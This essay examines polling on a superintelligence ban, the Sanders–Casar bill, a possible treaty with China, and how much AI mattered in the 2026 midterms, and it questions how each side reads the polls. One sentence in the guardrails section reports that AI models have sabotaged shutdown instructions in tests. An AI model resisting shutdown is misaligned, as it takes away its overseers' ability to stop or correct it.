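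Even when they consider the prospect of China leading in AI, most people don't favour developing it as quickly as possible. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that support for doing so rose 14 points, to 33%, after respondents considered that prospect.

### What a treaty with China would change

In theory, a treaty that bound both countries would remove much of the conflict. If China slowed down too, the United States could be careful without falling behind. A voter could consistently reject a unilateral pause and support a joint one, and the split in the Politico poll suggests there may be many such voters.

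America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans do not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep to an agreement limiting AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. This distrust need not rule out a treaty, because inspections are designed for countries that don't trust each other. But the result suggests that support for a treaty without strong inspections may be fragile.

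Beliefs about which country is ahead also matter. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 36% of respondents thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called them about equal, and 33% were not sure. To those who think China is ahead, freezing development would mean making its lead permanent.

### Preferences in seven countries

A treaty would also need support in other countries, above all China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) provides the best comparison, a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals with different features, to estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

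Respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, then compared pairs of proposals for each use. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

Across all seven countries combined, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for international over national rules was only about three points, though it was stronger for warfare.

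People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, but people in the two countries that matter most did not. Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that this reflects the two countries' competitive positions, as in trade and environmental politics. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety over innovation, but the difference could be due to chance.

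These results don't show that the Chinese public would reject a treaty. The proposals concerned the regulation of AI in everyday and military uses, not a halt to superintelligence, and respondents on average rated even the less popular features above the midpoint of the scale. The 2,036 Chinese respondents came from a commercial survey firm's online sample, and some may have been reluctant to favour anything that would limit their government's authority.

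## How each side uses the polls, and how far the claims hold

### The claim of a public mandate

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), they want the ban to stay in place until there is both a broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

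The institute released its poll of 2,000 adults at the same time. Its president, Max Tegmark, summed up the results as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", and added that experts want to ban it. Nolan (2025) repeated the line the same day in a Fortune article, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*.

Tegmark's 95% is everyone except the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. It includes the 64% who wanted it never built, or built only once shown to be safe. It also includes about 11% who accepted development through normal business, 16% whose position the pollster called ambiguous, and a few per cent who apparently gave no clear answer. So about a third of the 95% expressed no objection to building superintelligence.

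The slogan is probably true if taken literally, because "race" fairly describes building something as quickly as possible, and a person can accept commercial development without wanting a race. But "don't want" covers people with no view as well as people who object, and the remark about experts suggests that all of these people sympathise with a ban. The institute also described the 5% as supporters of the status quo, but companies are already developing AI through normal business, so that description fits the 11% at least as well. The survey does support the claim that 64% of Americans don't want anyone to build superintelligence now.

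It is harder to tell when the "buy-in" condition would be met, because the signatories set no threshold and name no way of measuring it. The institute's own poll suggests that if scientists agreed superintelligence was safe, half of adults would accept it and 30% would still refuse. It is unclear whether that would count as strong buy-in. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban moved by 42 points when the alternative changed, so whoever wrote the question could strongly influence whether the prohibition ended.

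Signatories also disagree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On his reading, many voters who prefer guardrails to a ban might support it too. It would then have broader public support, but as a milder policy than most people would understand by "prohibition".

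### The Sanders–Casar bill

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Besides the permanent ban and the temporary pause, the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write the safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing advanced systems and get its approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

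Data for Progress published its finding of 68% support on 9 September, two weeks before the bill's unveiling. Common Dreams presented the result as voters backing the bill, but respondents can only have judged an outline. Sanders had described superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control", in a post that Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, is much broader and includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, whether or not it is out of control.

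A system that merely matches people is close to what the Future of Life Institute's survey called expert-level AI, and only 17% of the adults surveyed wanted that never developed. The 68% is decent evidence that voters like the idea Sanders announced, but poor evidence that they want a permanent ban as broad as the one in the summary.

In his posts that week, Sanders based his case on warnings from people inside the AI companies rather than on the poll. If those warnings are right, the bill could be a good idea even if it were unpopular.

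Other politicians did not act as though two-thirds of voters wanted them to sign up. Before the midterms, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders' call for AI companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control. None embraced it and about half did not respond, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticising it, saying "A pause is fine — but then what?"

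Some politicians offered milder plans. Democratic Representative Josh Gottheimer and Republican Representative Mike Lawler proposed voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents, Common Dreams reports. Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

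The candidates may have stayed silent because they thought the support was too shallow to be worth the trouble, or because they thought it was real enough to make attacking Sanders risky. Sanders can also cite his backing of a moratorium on data centres in late 2025 as a precedent. Most Democrats who were asked about it said no, but within a year candidates in both parties were proposing pauses of their own.

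### Standards instead of a ban?

AIPI tells legislators that the same public wants binding standards. In early 2026 it polled ten toss-up House districts and eight states with competitive Senate races. In both polls, 81% preferred guardrails to no regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, AIPI's sister advocacy group, as saying this was "why we need AI legislation now". The question didn't offer a ban as a choice, so the result doesn't measure support for one.

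AIPI's June survey is much better evidence, since guardrails beat both a ban and no regulation head to head. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner. It is hard to argue that most voters preferred either alternative.

The AI Policy Institute says most of its policy questions pair each option with the strongest objection to it, but it didn't tell voters that the guardrails might fail. Its own report notes that AI models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in tests and that researchers have long considered reliable shutdown an open problem.

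In AIPI's most popular result, 86% of voters polled wanted a "guaranteed" off switch on the most powerful systems. If Congress required a real guarantee and no company could provide one, the standard would stop those systems just as a temporary ban would. Whether standards are an alternative to a ban or lead to one therefore depends partly on whether companies can build such a switch, which a poll of voters can't show.

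The think tank Third Way reached a similar conclusion from a July 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters. Whittaker (2026), in *Proceed with Caution*, writes that voters want policymakers to "manage AI, not stop it". The claim that voters want AI managed is well supported, since 84% favoured safety standards for the most powerful models. As evidence that they don't want it stopped, she cites a pause on building data centres, which was among the three least popular proposals. But 65% of voters supported that pause, and it ranked low only because nearly every other proposal was more popular. It would also pause construction, not the development of AI.

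### The argument from China

Opponents of a pause argue that it would hand the lead to China. President Trump said in September 2026, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* attributes the same argument against regulation to Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. The leaders of the political network Leading the Future also present rapid development and light regulation as crucial to the race with China, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The network announced about $100 million in backing in 2025 from technology investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman.

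This argument is about consequences, so it could be right whatever the public thinks. Opponents who also want to claim public support can cite a March 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters that Napolitan News published. In it, 43% preferred letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33% preferred strict regulations that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader", and 23% were not sure.

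The question gave a drawback only for the strict option. If the pollster had added that limited regulation might allow a dangerous accident, the result might well have been different. Change Research polled 1,741 registered voters a month earlier and reports that voters who weigh the trade-off choose rules even at the risk of losing the lead. Opinion is unlikely to have reversed in a month, so the wording probably explains much of the difference.

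Even Trump's voters are divided over racing China on AI. In a Politico poll covered in *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026), his MAGA supporters split 42% to 42% between making AI safe and beating China. Among his other voters, 54% put safety first even if China developed AI faster.

Opponents can fairly object that campaigners wrote many of the questions about pauses and bans, but the industry's polls deserve the same suspicion. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that Leading the Future and Public First, a rival group that supports stronger safeguards, each shared a poll of a Democratic House primary in New York. The results differed starkly, and each side took its own as a sign that its spending was working. Asking people whom they will vote for leaves much less room for loaded wording than asking about superintelligence,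 but sponsors presumably have other ways of getting a welcome number, such as deciding who counts as a likely voter or which polls to release.

The objection about wording does not explain away the demand for regulation either. A May 2026 poll by Fox News, which has no obvious interest in promoting AI rules, found that 80% of registered voters would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

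### How much do voters care?

Salience is a more serious problem for supporters of a ban. People can sincerely favour a policy and still never vote on it.

In July 2026, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* found that 63% of likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI. But 84% of likely voters in the same poll named the economy, immigration, healthcare or threats to democracy as their top issue, leaving at most 16% for AI and all other issues combined.

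Among technology issues, people worry most about threats to themselves and their families. The biggest concern in Third Way's survey was online predators targeting children, and scams also ranked very high. The pace of AI development ranked in the bottom half, and competition with China ranked last. Those who dismiss a pause because the public gives it low priority therefore face the same objection when they appeal to the race with China.

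Rankings depend on the list a pollster draws up, so open-ended answers are a useful check. Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 adults answer questions about AI aloud, in their own words, in a "focus poll" from 23 March to 3 April 2026. The firm's *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* lists a lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation as the most common worries. The published findings come no closer to superintelligence than a few people's remarks that even the builders of AI don't seem to feel in control, although the survey took place months before the resignations and warnings of September.

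Both sides could quote findings from the November 2026 midterm elections. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI ranked last among the factors that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most of the about 80,000 people in the AP Voter Poll named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country.

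Yet over half of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres.

These results are compatible, because a voter can name only one top issue but can call any number of things a major factor without having to rank them. In the exit polls, most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the issue mattered more than this suggests, because candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so voters had little choice on the issue. That is plausible, and it would also explain why Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't.

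People can vote against a data centre for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, however. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) attributes the opposition to electricity rates, water use and doubts about jobs. In Third Way's survey, 55% of daily AI users viewed AI favourably, yet half of them viewed data centres unfavourably.

AIPI's best evidence on the other side is that 74% of likely voters expect AI to become a more important political issue. That is a forecast mostly about other people, and a voter can make it without planning to vote differently. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% say it is essential or important that the 2028 presidential candidates have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Hardly anyone would call a clear plan unimportant, and some of the 81% may care only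 about job protection.

Still, the 74% may well prove right. Emerson found that opposition to local data centres rose from 42% to 63% between December 2025 and July 2026, and an issue that can grow that fast could look very different by 2028.

### From public concern to a lasting moratorium

Scholars also use the polls as evidence of rising public concern, which is one reason to think that an international moratorium could become stable. A worried public might punish any leader who broke the moratorium, and leaders who expected that would be less tempted to break it.

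Whether concern is rising depends on the measure. Hostility to data centres has risen sharply, but Pew's measure of general concern has been almost flat since 2023. To sustain the moratorium, concern would also have to continue after development stopped. The alarming news might then stop too, while people still missed whatever medicines or products they thought AI would have brought them.

Public support for a ban or a treaty does not mean that a government will adopt one. In the United States, a ban needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), but Trump remains president and rejects what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Voters would not push him hard towards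 a treaty either. In the May Fox poll, they split 51% to 49% between coordinating AI regulation with other countries and acting alone, and six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone.

A stable moratorium would also have to bind China, whose leaders don't face competitive elections. American polls can't show what would make those leaders keep an agreement.

Data centres are the one case where public anger about AI has quickly become policy. New York passed a one-year moratorium on the largest ones, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania grew more sceptical of them as their elections approached. But people who live near a data centre can see it, blame it for their electricity bills and sometimes vote on it directly. Training a new AI model doesn't affect neighbours in these ways, so a moratorium on training would depend on national politicians acting on a concern that very few voters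 yet rank first.
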